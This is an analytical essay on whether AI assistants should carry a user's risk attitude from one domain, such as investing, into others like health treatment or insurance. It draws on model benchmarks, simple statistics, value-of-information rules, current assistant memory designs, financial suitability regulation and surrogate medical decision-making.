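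Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. From most cautious to boldest, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2. Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks, a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, their published ranks give a score of 0.62, which is not statistically significant. Grok 4 was also erratic within tasks, but the perfect score is weak evidence of a consistent order because it excludes the only model that broke that order.

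Even a ranking of the models that held perfectly across domains would not help a developer predict how much risk a model will take in a new domain, though it might help them guess which of two models will take more.

The models also clustered near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very bold. Sample size explains some of this difference, since six people drawn at random from a bell curve typically span only about half the range of 100 people. But Fish and colleagues also found less variation among 29 models than among 547 people. A user far from average may therefore find no off-the-shelf model that suits her.

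Sun and colleagues present the models' consistency as human-like, because they regard risk attitude in people as a "stable, cross-domain behavioral disposition". They cite, among other works, the 2002 paper that introduced DOSPERT, but its main finding was that people's risk taking differs between domains. Their own 100 participants did all three tasks, so they could have checked whether people ranked similarly in risk taking on each task, but they report no such correlations. People's risk taking in one domain only weakly predicts their risk taking in another, so the participants' ranks were probably much less consistent than those of the five models. If so, the models differ from their users in how consistent they are across domains.

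### When the model's tendency replaces the user's

Suppose Dana is bold with her savings and careful about her health. She would choose a treatment that gives her 7 more years for certain over one that gives an even chance of 15 or 2. A model that compares averages would choose the gamble, because it averages 8.5 years. With investments, the same model might be more cautious than she is. Unless someone tells it how her attitudes differ, it will treat the two domains much alike, or even reverse her pattern.

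A model that responds to the setting, as Opus 5 does, might share Dana's caution about health. But its caution would not be based on anything about her, and the model would treat a user with the opposite pattern the same way. Its sensitivity to the setting is useful to Dana only if her own preferences can override it.

Developers can change a model's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to match preset levels of risk tolerance with high precision. Instructions also have a large effect, but not always a sensible one. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested instructions about risk in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy in these auctions is to bid exactly what the item is worth, whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. But models told to be risk averse underbid by about 1.8 times as much as models without that instruction,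 and Claude overbid when told to seek risk. Similarly, an assistant that learns that Dana is a bold investor could take more risk in decisions where her boldness is irrelevant.

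## Methods for using evidence from one domain in another

Dana's assistant could treat her investment score in four ways when it sets her deductible or helps her choose a treatment. It could use one profile for everything, which would place her at the 90th percentile in every domain. It could keep a separate profile for each domain and treat her as average about health until it learned otherwise. It could use partial transfer, which would place her somewhere between the average and her investment score. Or it could ask her. If the developer knows the correlation between the domains, partial transfer predicts at least as well on average as a single profile or separate profiles. When the domains are only weakly related, though, partial transfer is hardly better than treating her as average, and one good question can be far more informative than her whole investment record.

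### How far to move from the average

Let x be a person's score in the old domain and y her score in the new one. Both scores are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. If the assistant guesses b × x for some number b, its average squared error is

1 − 2br + b²

The average squared error is smallest when b = r, so the best guess of this form is r × x. The average squared error is then 1 − r², and the standard deviation around the guess is √(1 − r²).

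The 90th percentile corresponds to x = 1.28. With a correlation of 0.5, the guess for Dana is 0.64, which is the 74th percentile, and the remaining standard deviation is √0.75, or about 0.87. If both scores follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that her true position lies within

0.64 ± 1.96 × 0.87

which runs from about the 14th percentile to the 99th. With a correlation of 0.1, the guess is the 55th percentile and the range runs from about the 3rd to the 98th. For someone with no profile at all, it would run from the 2.5th to the 97.5th, so in that case her investment score rules out almost nothing.

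A developer might only want to know whether a person who is bolder than average in one domain is also bolder than average in another. For a randomly chosen person, the chance of falling on the same side of average in both is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

which is 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 53% for 0.1, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Dana's investment score is well above average, so her own chances of being bolder than average in the new domain are slightly better, at 77% and 55%.

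The formula for squared error also covers the two simpler methods. Copying the old score sets b to 1 and gives an error of 2(1 − r). Treating everyone as average sets b to 0 and gives an error of 1.

| Correlation | Copy the old score | Treat as average | Partial transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 0.34 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

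If risk attitudes in investing and another domain have a correlation below 0.5, copying a user's investment score to that domain is worse than ignoring it. Most correlations researchers have found between domains are below 0.5, so using one risk profile for every domain would usually be worse than using none.

The relevant correlation is between the stored profile and Dana's actual preferences. Noise in the outcome makes published correlations too low, but dividing them by the square root of the outcome's reliability corrects for this. In the experiment that gave the same people gambles over money and over health, this raises the correlation from 0.34 to 0.34 ÷ √0.46, or about 0.50. That figure is optimistic for Dana's treatment, since her score comes from a questionnaire about investing and not from gambles. For her deductible, even 0.1 is optimistic, because the Alcoa employees' investment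 choices correlated with their health insurance choices at only about 0.05.

The percentile still has to be converted into a predicted choice. The first row below shows the share of customers in Dana's position who choose each deductible (invented figures). The other rows give the forecast for Dana.

| | $250 | $500 | $1,000 | $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All such customers | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
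| Dana, correlation 0.1 | 16% | 28% | 31% | 24% |
| Dana, correlation 0.5 | 4% | 19% | 36% | 41% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the 74th percentile falls among the people who choose $1,000, but the most likely choice is $2,500. Which amount the assistant should pick depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as on the forecast.

### Learning from choices in the new domain

Partial transfer gives the assistant a starting point, which it can improve once Dana makes some choices about health. A hierarchical model does this by splitting each person's position in a domain into two parts:

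position in a domain = general part + domain part

The general part is the same in every domain, and the domain-specific parts are unrelated to one another. If the general part accounts for the same share of the variance in every domain, that share equals the correlation between any two domains. The model is hierarchical because the developer uses the records of many users to estimate how people vary, then uses those estimates to interpret the few records it has about Dana. Xu and colleagues describe personalised agents similarly, with past data as a prior (a starting belief) that new interactions refine.

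Data from several old domains help isolate the general part of a user's risk attitude. Suppose every pair of domains correlates at one third, roughly the average for the DOSPERT domains after removing differences that everyone shares. One old domain then predicts the new one with a correlation of 0.33, and the best combination of four predicts it with a correlation of 0.47. Adding more domains could never raise the correlation above √(1/3), or about 0.58, because the part of the user's attitude specific to the new domain, such as health, doesn't appear in the others.

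Evidence from the new domain has no such limit. Suppose the assistant gives Dana some tasks about health and averages the results. It should weight its starting guess and the new average by their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error:

new guess = (m/v + n × a/s) ÷ (1/v + n/s)

Here m is the starting guess, v is its remaining variance, n is the number of tasks, a is their average result, and s is the error variance of a single task. In the case with a correlation of 0.5, m is 0.64 and v is 0.75. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.25 for behavioural measures, and if each task has that reliability, s is 3. The table shows Dana's predicted percentile if her results average one standard deviation below the mean.

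| Health tasks so far | Starting from her investments | Starting from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74th | 50th |
| 1 | 62nd | 40th |
| 4 | 43rd | 28th |
| 12 | 28th | 21st |

In this case the investment score counts for exactly as much as one noisy health task. With a correlation of 0.1, it counts for about 3% as much. A question about her willingness to take health risks, with the typical reliability of 0.61 for such ratings, would count for nearly five times as much as the investment score even in the favourable case. This comparison somewhat overstates the question's value, because an answer can be reliable and still reflect her attitude to seat belts more than to surgery. But evidence from another domain clearly matters most before the assistant has any from the relevant one. The training method in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*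 follows the same order, starting from a user's history in old domains and then adapting to five examples from the new one.

The assistant should give full weight only to choices Dana makes herself, because people often leave earlier settings in place, as the Alcoa records showed. If it picks a high deductible for her and she says nothing, it might record her silence as a bold choice and become more confident in its own guess.

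It also matters whether the developer does this calculation explicitly or gives the language model all of Dana's records and hopes it will weigh them properly. In the formula, a domain unrelated to health gets a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the result. Language models don't seem to exclude unrelated information this way. Zhao and colleagues found that adding unrelated preferences to useful ones made models less accurate. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026), which tested 54 models on real users' records, found that questions drawing on several areas of life stayed difficult even when the models received ideal context.

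### When to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when an assistant should ask a user a question. The assistant works out how good its best choice would be on average after hearing the answer, then subtracts how good its best choice is now. It asks the question only if the difference outweighs the user's time and attention. If the answer would remove all doubt, the difference is the loss the assistant expects from acting now.

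Suppose Dana's assistant must choose between a high and a low deductible, and people who are bolder than average about insurance prefer the high one. With a correlation of 0.1, there is a 55% chance that Dana prefers it. The table shows how the best guess and the expected loss depend on how bad each mistake would be.

| Situation | Cost if wrongly high | Cost if wrongly low | Best guess | Expected loss |
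|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | $300 | $300 | High | $135 |
| Dana can switch cheaply | $20 | $20 | High | $9 |
| She couldn't pay a large bill | $3,000 | $300 | Low | $165 |
| Same, but the low deductible costs little extra | $3,000 | $5 | Low | $2.75 |

If asking a question costs the equivalent of $10, the assistant should ask when each mistake would cost $300, or when a large bill would be ruinous but the safe option is also expensive. Otherwise it should act without asking. When one mistake would be much worse than the other, the assistant may need to pick the low deductible even for someone who probably prefers the high one. This difference doesn't always make asking more worthwhile, because there is little to gain from a question when the safe option costs almost nothing.

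A better profile reduces the need to ask. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that Dana prefers the high deductible rises to 77%, and the expected loss falls from $135 to $69 if both mistakes cost the same. Imperfect answers are also worth less than the table suggests. If Dana's answer had only an 80% chance of being right, acting on it would leave an expected loss of $60. Asking would then save $75 when the correlation is 0.1 but only $9 when it is 0.5. "Could you pay a bill of $3,000 next month?" might therefore be worth asking when "How do you feel about risk?" is not.

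Dong and colleagues tested the rule on a guessing game in which a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. Agents using the rule kept asking about diagnoses after agents with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, which varied the task and the penalty for each question. It did less well when the penalty was high. In one series of games, it scored below the best alternative at the two highest penalties, and at the highest it would have scored better by asking nothing. The models' confidence estimates were also less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. An assistant may therefore estimate the value of a question least accurately in medicine, where the stakes are high.

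Whether an assistant should ask before acting also depends on whether the user can correct a mistake. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and then hearing a correction. In tests with simulated users, the paper's method asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, while the alternatives asked more. On cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, it satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, with about one eleventh of the questions. Letting ordinary reasoning models think for longer did not have this effect, because they mostly used the extra effort to work on their answers and asked very little.

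By this reasoning, the assistant could draft Dana's complaint without asking, because she can reword it, but should check with her before sending it. It should also ask her about the treatment first, because she can't reverse an operation. The deductible is harder to judge, because she may be free to change it during the year but not notice that it is wrong until a bill arrives. How much a mistake would harm her depends on whether she would notice it in time and whether the insurer would let her switch.

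Both methods look only one step ahead and count only the benefit to the current task. Dana's answer about how large a bill she could afford might guide her choice of dental insurance, car insurance and emergency savings, so the question could be worth asking even if the benefit to any one of those decisions wouldn't justify it.

The rule also assigns no value to asking Dana when the assistant can already predict her answer, even if she wants to make the decision herself.

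### Starting from a general class

Clatterbuck and colleagues' scheme avoids most of this calculation. It uses Dana's general rating to put her in one of five classes, and all learning after that takes place within each domain. Experts label the possible actions in each domain from extremely safe to extremely risky, or the labels are based on a statistical measure such as the worst 5% of outcomes. The agent for Dana's class then takes the actions with the matching label.

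Clatterbuck and colleagues chose broad classes because exact measurements of risk attitudes are unreliable, and a model that fits noisy answers closely will also fit the noise. They predict that matching users to ready-made classes may work better than relying on learning alone, though nobody has tested this yet.

It seems odd to start from a general class and then forbid generalising from one domain to another. If Dana's general answer is evidence about her attitude to health risks, it must be because attitudes in different domains share a general part, and her investments are evidence about that part too. Frey and colleagues' figures suggest that the two kinds of evidence are about equally weak. The general question correlated with their general factor at 0.57 and a typical measure did so at 0.44, so the question should correlate with a typical measure at about 0.57 × 0.44, or 0.25. Two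 typical measures from different domains should correlate at about 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19. Accuracy alone therefore can't justify accepting one kind of evidence and banning the other.

Clatterbuck and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They cite the German survey, in which answers about different domains correlated at about 0.5, as evidence that a general assessment has some value, though they still worry about overgeneralisation. But the same correlations would equally justify using Dana's answer about investing as a starting point for estimating Dana's attitude to health risks.

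The proposal is easier to defend as a rule about which evidence Dana has authorised the agent to use than as a rule about which evidence predicts best. She gives the general answer knowing that the agent will use it everywhere, but when she bought her shares, she did not agree to let the agent use that purchase in decisions about her medical care. Read this way, the two parts of the scheme are consistent.

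The scheme still has two problems. First, it applies the general answer at full strength, so someone who answers 9 starts in the boldest class in every domain. With a correlation of 0.25, a person at the 90th percentile on the general question should start at only about the 63rd percentile in a typical domain, which is close to average. Second, the agent may give Dana a different risk profile if her behaviour clashes strongly with her answer. If the new profile covers all domains, bold investing could change how the agent handles her health decisions. Developers could avoid this by reassigning her only in the domain where the clash occurred.

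They could also ask a separate 0-to-10 question for each domain. Dohmen and colleagues found that the question about a given domain best predicted behaviour in that domain, and five extra questions would take a user very little time.

### What current assistants remember

Product documentation mostly describes stored facts, goals and preferences, not risk scores. But a remembered remark such as "I'm happy to take big risks with my savings" can serve as a risk profile, so it matters in which conversations the assistant can use it.

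ChatGPT has moved from a separate memory for health towards a shared one. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026), health conversations had their own memories and could use context from other chats, but health information could not flow back out. Now, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* and its *Health Privacy Notice* (updated 19 November 2026), conversations that use a person's health data can create memories for future chats if memory is on, although the synced records do not create memories directly. Users who want to keep health memories separate can create a project whose memory stays inside it.

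OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes financial memories as a type that ChatGPT uses specifically for financial conversations. General memory, by contrast, can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude uses one memory for ordinary chats and for longer tasks it runs in the cloud. By default, it does not store sensitive topics such as health, but users can switch them on. *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* adds that each project has a separate memory. Microsoft separates health more strictly. Its *About Copilot Health* states that the general assistant does not receive health conversations, though new users can choose to import information from their earlier chats once. Google's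 *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a single list of saved information.

| Assistant | Where health memories go | What users can see and change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General memory, unless the user sets up a separate project | A summary that they can correct but that may leave things out; financial memories, which they can view and delete |
| Claude | Nowhere by default; general or project memory if the user opts in | Every remembered topic, which they can edit or delete |
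| Copilot Health | A separate Health Profile | The profile, which they can edit or delete |
| Gemini | One list, if the user saves them | The list, which they can edit or delete |

Separate storage protects privacy, but it does not give Dana a separate risk profile for each domain. Under ChatGPT's January design, a remark about her bold investments could have influenced advice about her treatment, while her caution about surgery would have stayed in the health area. The design therefore allowed the transfer least likely to suit her. Claude's default could have a similar effect. If its memory holds her views on investing but nothing about her health, then when she asks about treatment, the only remembered evidence of her attitude to risk will come from investing.

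Keeping Dana's health memory fully separate from other domains doesn't determine what the assistant should assume while that memory is empty. The assistant might assume Dana's risk attitude is average or follow the model's own tendencies. A single shared memory could still hold separate risk profiles if each entry recorded its domain and the assistant used it only in that domain or gave it less weight in others.

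Sorting memories by topic is hard. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) had seven models sort memories into categories such as health, finance, housing and personal. The models put most of them under "personal", which covered hobbies, lifestyle, preferences and personality traits. They would probably put "Dana likes taking risks" there too, with nothing to show that she was talking about shares.

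Users can correct such an entry only if they can see it. In Claude's list, Dana would see a topic describing her as a risk taker, and she could add that this applies only to her investments. ChatGPT's summary might omit the entry, and an assistant that infers her boldness from her connected accounts each time may never write it down. In either case, her best protection is to tell the assistant explicitly not to judge her attitude to medical risks from her investments.

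## Practice with human agents: financial advisers and medical surrogates

Financial advisers and medical surrogates already have detailed rules for making risky choices on someone else's behalf. An adviser recommends or buys investments for a client, and can usually ask her about her attitude to risk. A surrogate, often a relative, chooses treatment for a patient who can't speak for herself, and has to infer her attitude to risk from whatever they know of her.

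### What an adviser has to establish

In the European Union, the suitability rules of MiFID II, the main law on investment services, apply when a firm gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio. Article 54 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires the firm to have a reasonable basis for believing that each transaction passes three tests:

1. It meets the client's investment objectives, including her risk tolerance.
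2. She can bear the financial risks.
3. She has enough experience and knowledge to understand them.

Risk tolerance in the first test means how much investment risk the client is willing to take. The second test is about her capacity for loss, or how much she could lose and still meet her needs and commitments. The firm also has to ask, where relevant, what the money is for and how long she wants to invest it.

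A transaction must pass all three tests, so great willingness can't make up for small capacity. Suppose Dana has $60,000 and needs $50,000 of it in two years for a deposit on a flat. She would happily put everything into shares. If her adviser allows for a 40% fall in share prices, her capacity of $10,000 limits her to

$10,000 ÷ 0.4 = $25,000

in shares, whatever her percentile on a questionnaire. If she inherited $100,000 tomorrow, the limit would disappear, although her attitude to risk would be the same.

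Guidance from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, defines risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness to lose some or all of [the] original investment" for a chance of higher returns. A broker's file that lists Dana's tolerance as low could therefore mean that she dislikes losses or that she can't afford them. Only a dislike of losses would be evidence about which medical treatment she prefers.

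FINRA's *2111. Suitability* lists risk tolerance as one of nine items in a customer's investment profile, along with her age, other investments, financial situation, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon and need for ready cash. The rule no longer applies to recommendations covered by *Regulation Best Interest*, a newer federal rule that requires brokers to act in retail customers' best interest and not put their own interests first. The newer rule keeps the same nine items. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* adds that an adviser who recommends a type of account should consider whether the customer prefers to make her own investment decisions, which no measure of risk attitude would reveal.

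European lawmakers agreed on a draft revision of their rules that listed the ability to bear full or partial losses separately from risk tolerance, according to the European Parliament's *Deal on new measures to boost citizens' investments in financial markets*. Parliament rejected the agreement in November 2026 (EPRS, *Plenary round-up*, 2026), and the file is now with the Council, which represents the member states.

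### Does tolerance belong to the client or to the account?

FINRA allows an investor to have different risk tolerances for different accounts, as long as the firm has evidence that the customer intends this. The firm then may not use parts of one account's profile to justify a recommendation that would be wrong for another. If Dana takes risks with her retirement account but is careful with the money for her flat, her broker can't justify recommending a speculative stock for the flat account by pointing to the retirement account.

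Of these rules, this one comes closest to a ban on transfer, and it applies even within investing. Brokers must still ask about a customer's other investments. They may judge a recommendation against her whole portfolio if she agrees, but not if she wants every recommendation to match her stated tolerance. So a broker may use what he knows about one account when advising on another, but a customer's willingness to take risks in one does not permit him to recommend risky investments in the other.

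The guidance now has a weaker legal status because it interprets Rule 2111, and the text of Regulation Best Interest does not repeat the ban on borrowing between profiles. It is still a useful model for an assistant that holds several profiles of the same person.

Regulators also discourage advisers from guessing at missing information. FINRA tells brokers not to make assumptions about anything a customer declines to disclose, though they may still make a recommendation if they know enough without it. The SEC's staff say that advisers without sufficient information should generally decline to advise until they get it. The European regulation forbids a recommendation when the firm lacks the required information.

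If Dana had refused to answer the question, an assistant that placed her at the 55th percentile for insurance because of her shares would be doing what FINRA forbids. A broker, however, can decline to recommend anything, and Dana will keep her cash. Her assistant may have no such neutral option, because when enrolment closes she will have either some deductible or no insurance at all. The assistant would therefore need to ask her well before the deadline.

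### Questionnaires and automated advice

ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the EU's financial markets regulator, tell investment firms to avoid letting clients rate their own risk tolerance. A firm should ask how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk.

An answer such as "15% in a year" is more useful than a rating of 7 out of 10 because it gives the adviser a level of risk, while the rating mostly indicates how the client compares with other people. It isn't obviously more accurate, though, because people tend to take more risks with imaginary money, as they did in Holt and Laury's experiments. A client who says she could accept a 15% loss may sell in a panic after losing 10%.

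The evidence that questionnaires predict portfolios is modest. Answers in the German panel survey predicted whether people held shares, but students' financial scores on DOSPERT correlated only 0.37 with the financial risks they had taken. It is hard to judge the questionnaires from advisers' records, because an adviser who follows the rules matches the portfolio to the answers. A close match might show only that the adviser complied.

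Some firms infer questionnaire answers from a client's past transactions. ESMA permits them to pre-fill a questionnaire about knowledge and experience this way, but only if the information is objective, pertinent and reliable, and the client can correct each answer. An assistant that reads Dana's brokerage account could draft her risk profile in the same way, show her the line "accepts large swings in value", and let her add "only in my retirement account".

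Automation does not reduce a firm's responsibility under the European regulation. ESMA also expects providers of robo-advice, meaning automated investment advice or portfolio management, to

- explain how far humans are involved, and whether the advice rests on the questionnaire alone or also on other accounts;
- catch inconsistent answers, for example by alerting the client or flagging them for review;
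- test their algorithms regularly, and suspend advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable.

In its guidelines, ESMA considers a tool unfit for assessing suitability if it classifies clients broadly, which is a difficulty for Clatterbuck and colleagues' proposal to sort users into five classes. The proposal is compatible with the guidelines if the class is only one input and the agent separately checks what the user can afford and what she is trying to achieve. An agent that chose a portfolio from the class alone would fall short of the standard that ESMA sets for advisers.

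ESMA also worries about firms that nudge clients to update their profiles so that a product appears suitable. It recommends checking for profiles that change too often or just before a recommended investment. A developer that earns commission on insurance would be similarly tempted to read more or less risk tolerance into Dana's remarks, depending on which policy pays the higher commission.

### Choosing as the patient would

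Few patients who lose the ability to decide have left written instructions, and those who did often hadn't foreseen the decision that now has to be made. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) describes the two standards that then guide surrogates. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate makes the choice the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate chooses whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

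Suppose Dana is unconscious and her brother has to choose between the bold treatment and the mild one. Under substituted judgement, her attitude to medical risk is central. If he is confident that she would have gambled on a full recovery, he should choose the bold treatment, even if he thinks it unwise. Under the best-interests standard, he could give her wishes great weight and still decide that the mild treatment is better for her.

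*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates substituted judgement into a factual question (what the patient would have decided in these circumstances) and a moral claim (that the surrogate ought to follow the answer). Even a perfect prediction would answer only the factual question.

In a 2006 systematic review, Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices about two thirds of the time. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* still cites errors in about a third of cases as a challenge to the standard.

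An overall accuracy of two thirds doesn't show how much relatives know about the particular patient. If two thirds of patients would accept a certain treatment, anyone who always guessed "accept" would be right just as often without knowing the patient.

Surrogates keep their authority despite this error rate. Dana's brother is entitled to decide for her because of his relationship to her or because she appointed him, and a stranger would not gain that right by predicting her choices more accurately.

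### Predicting a patient's wishes by computer

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model, the Patient Preference Predictor, to help surrogates. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical medical situations and about their background, health, general attitudes, values and experiences. The model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want. Rid and Wendler expected it to predict an average person's preferences at least as accurately as surrogates do.

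A model that is no better than a relative could still be useful as a second opinion. Suppose that both are right two thirds of the time, whatever the patient would want, and that their errors are independent. They agree in

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

of cases, and when they agree they are right 80% of the time (4/9 ÷ 5/9). When they disagree, each is as likely to be right as the other. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a relative who doesn't know what the patient would want may also guess what most people want, and then the two would make the same mistakes.

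Critics objected that a patient's treatment should reflect her own values rather than her similarity to other people of her age or religion. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, 2024) responded by proposing to fine-tune a language model on data about the individual patient. The data could include non-medical material, such as social media posts.

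*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 reply that calls the personalised predictor a P4, proposes a different AI tool. A dilemma like the one in its title is easy to construct for Dana. If she has written plainly about which treatments she would accept, her brother can read that himself. If she has written mostly about shares, the model has to extrapolate from investing to surgery, and its prediction is only as good as the link between her attitudes to risk in the two. The dilemma is weaker if she has left small hints about illness and risk scattered through thousands of messages, because a model could read them all in an emergency and a relative could not.

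The proposers answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They accept that some of the concerns have weight but argue that these are not decisive reasons against developing a personalised predictor, which would be something like a "digital psychological twin" of the patient. But if personal data add as little to demographic details as they did in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, a personalised model might predict little better than the one proposed in 2014 while costing more.

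Surrogate decisions in medicine can therefore draw on evidence from outside medicine. Rid and Wendler's surveys would cover general attitudes, and the personalised version would learn from whatever the patient wrote. Both proposals treat such material only as evidence of what she would have chosen about her treatment, so neither would take a bold investment as an instruction to operate. Whether investment records would improve the predictions is an empirical question, but the correlation of 0.34 between gambles over money and over health suggests that they would help only a little.

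These proposals are also meant for patients who can't be asked what they want, so surrogates and predictors have to infer it. But Dana is awake and typing to her assistant, so it can explain the two treatments and ask which she prefers. If she later lost the ability to decide, her answers would be much better evidence for her brother than her portfolio.

### Do people take the same risks for others?

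A human agent who knows exactly what a client wants may still choose differently for her than for himself. In *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) pooled 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They found no overall difference between choices for oneself and choices for others, but the results differed between domains.

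| Type of decision | Compared with choices for themselves, people choosing for others were |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Bolder |
| Medical | More cautious |
| Financial, overall | No different |
| Financial gains | Bolder |
| Financial losses | More cautious |

If these averages applied to Dana's three requests, a human helper would lean towards the mild treatment and a blunter letter than he would send himself. He would also lean towards a low deductible, because insurance is a choice between a certain loss and a possible one. An agent's tendencies can therefore also vary across domains, and not necessarily in the same way as his client's.

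Most people are cautious about gains and take more risks to avoid losses. Both tendencies seem to weaken when the money belongs to somebody else, which makes sense if people feel less strongly about other people's gains and losses. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (2017) found a similar weakening in individuals. Risk-averse participants took more risks for a stranger than for themselves, and risk-seeking participants took fewer. This did not happen when they chose for a friend.

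Moving towards the middle is also sensible when choosing for a stranger. A person's own risk attitude is weak evidence of the stranger's, so he should start near the average, as partial transfer does. The experiment couldn't show whether participants reasoned this way or were less attached to their own preferences when the outcome was not theirs.

Closeness also mattered in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017). People were as cautious about a friend's gains as about their own, but less cautious about a stranger's. With losses, they took the most risk for themselves, less for a friend and the least for a stranger.

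The result for gains may depend on how people learn the odds. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), participants who learned about gambles from experience were more cautious about other people's gains than about their own, the opposite of the pooled result. The difference disappeared when participants were given a description of the gamble. *Gambling on others' health* (2024) still calls it unclear whether people's usual risk preferences carry over to decisions for others.

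All these studies compare what people choose for others with what they would choose for themselves. They don't show whether the recipients were happy with the result. A bold adviser who becomes more careful with a client's money may be moving closer to what the client wants, or may become more cautious than the client would like. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the greater caution some AI models show towards human recipients imitates a general human habit or suits the user.

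### One assistant across separate professions

Dana's financial adviser normally doesn't see her medical records, and her surgeon doesn't see her portfolio, so nobody needs a rule to stop the surgeon from inferring her attitude to an operation from her shares. If a single assistant has access to both, its developer has to decide what information from one domain it may use in the other.

FINRA's treatment of separate accounts suggests that the assistant could consider everything Dana has shared but justify each choice by what she wants in that domain, relying on a wider view only with her consent. For medicine, this would be stricter than current product designs, which mostly control where memories go, not what an assistant may use them to justify.

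Separating the domains completely would also cause problems, because losses in different domains draw on the same capacity for loss, even when a person's risk attitude varies between them. Suppose Dana could lose $5,000 this year without borrowing. Her adviser builds a portfolio that could fall by $4,000. An insurance broker asks whether she could pay a $3,000 medical bill, hears that she could, and sells her a policy with a $3,000 deductible. She can afford either loss but not both. ESMA expects advisers to ask about a client's regular financial commitments, but a bill that may never arrive is easy to leave out. An assistant that sees both decisions could notice the problem and suggest a lower deductible, without assuming anything about her risk attitude.

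Advisers' rule for conflicting profiles is harder to extend to a single user. When a couple invests together and their profiles differ significantly, ESMA tells firms to follow the most conservative objectives, the weaker finances and the lesser experience, or decline to advise. It considers averaging the couple's knowledge unlikely to serve their best interests. A developer might want to apply the same rule to one user whose profiles conflict, by always following the more cautious profile.

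But the rule protects one client from another's appetite for risk, whereas Dana's boldness about shares and her caution about surgery are both her own. Following the more cautious profile everywhere would override what she wants for her savings. It is also unclear what caution requires outside investing. The mild treatment avoids a bad failure but gives up the chance of a full recovery, and a timid letter to her employer may not solve the problem she is complaining about.

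## Moral arguments: when a user's risk profile has authority over a new choice

Even if Dana's assistant could tell from her brokerage record exactly which treatment she would choose, it could still be wrong for the assistant to book that treatment without asking her. Similarly, a pollster who could predict a citizen's vote perfectly would have no right to cast it for her. An assistant that books the bold treatment based on a forecast exposes Dana to a risk she hasn't accepted, because she would accept it only by choosing the treatment herself.

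The philosopher Johanna Thoma reports in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) that, in a meta-analysis, the choices people made for others were largely unrelated to their predictions of what those others would choose. That might be a failing on their part, so it doesn't settle what an agent ought to do.

Thoma distinguishes three views of how an agent should choose for someone whose risk attitude it knows. On the permissive view, it may use any reasonable attitude, including its own. On the required view, it must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, whatever the person's attitude is. On the deferential view, it must use the person's attitude.

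### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

A proxy agent adopts its user's risk attitude, while the developer of an off-the-shelf tool sets the tool's risk attitude or restricts it to a narrow range. The best argument for proxy agents is that people may care about the risks they run as well as about how things turn out. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. He has deprived her of something if she minds having her savings put at risk, even though she ends up slightly richer, but not if she cares only about money.

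The best argument for off-the-shelf tools is that a series of cautious choices can leave a person with much less of what she wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab showing how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have reached $389,519, with a largest loss of 14%, and an aggressive one $892,028, with a largest loss of 44.4%. An investor who sees these figures can pick a portfolio without anyone measuring her attitude to risk. The experts who chose the available portfolios have already left out extremes such as holding only shares. The figures don't prove that she should pick the aggressive portfolio, since she might have to sell after a fall.

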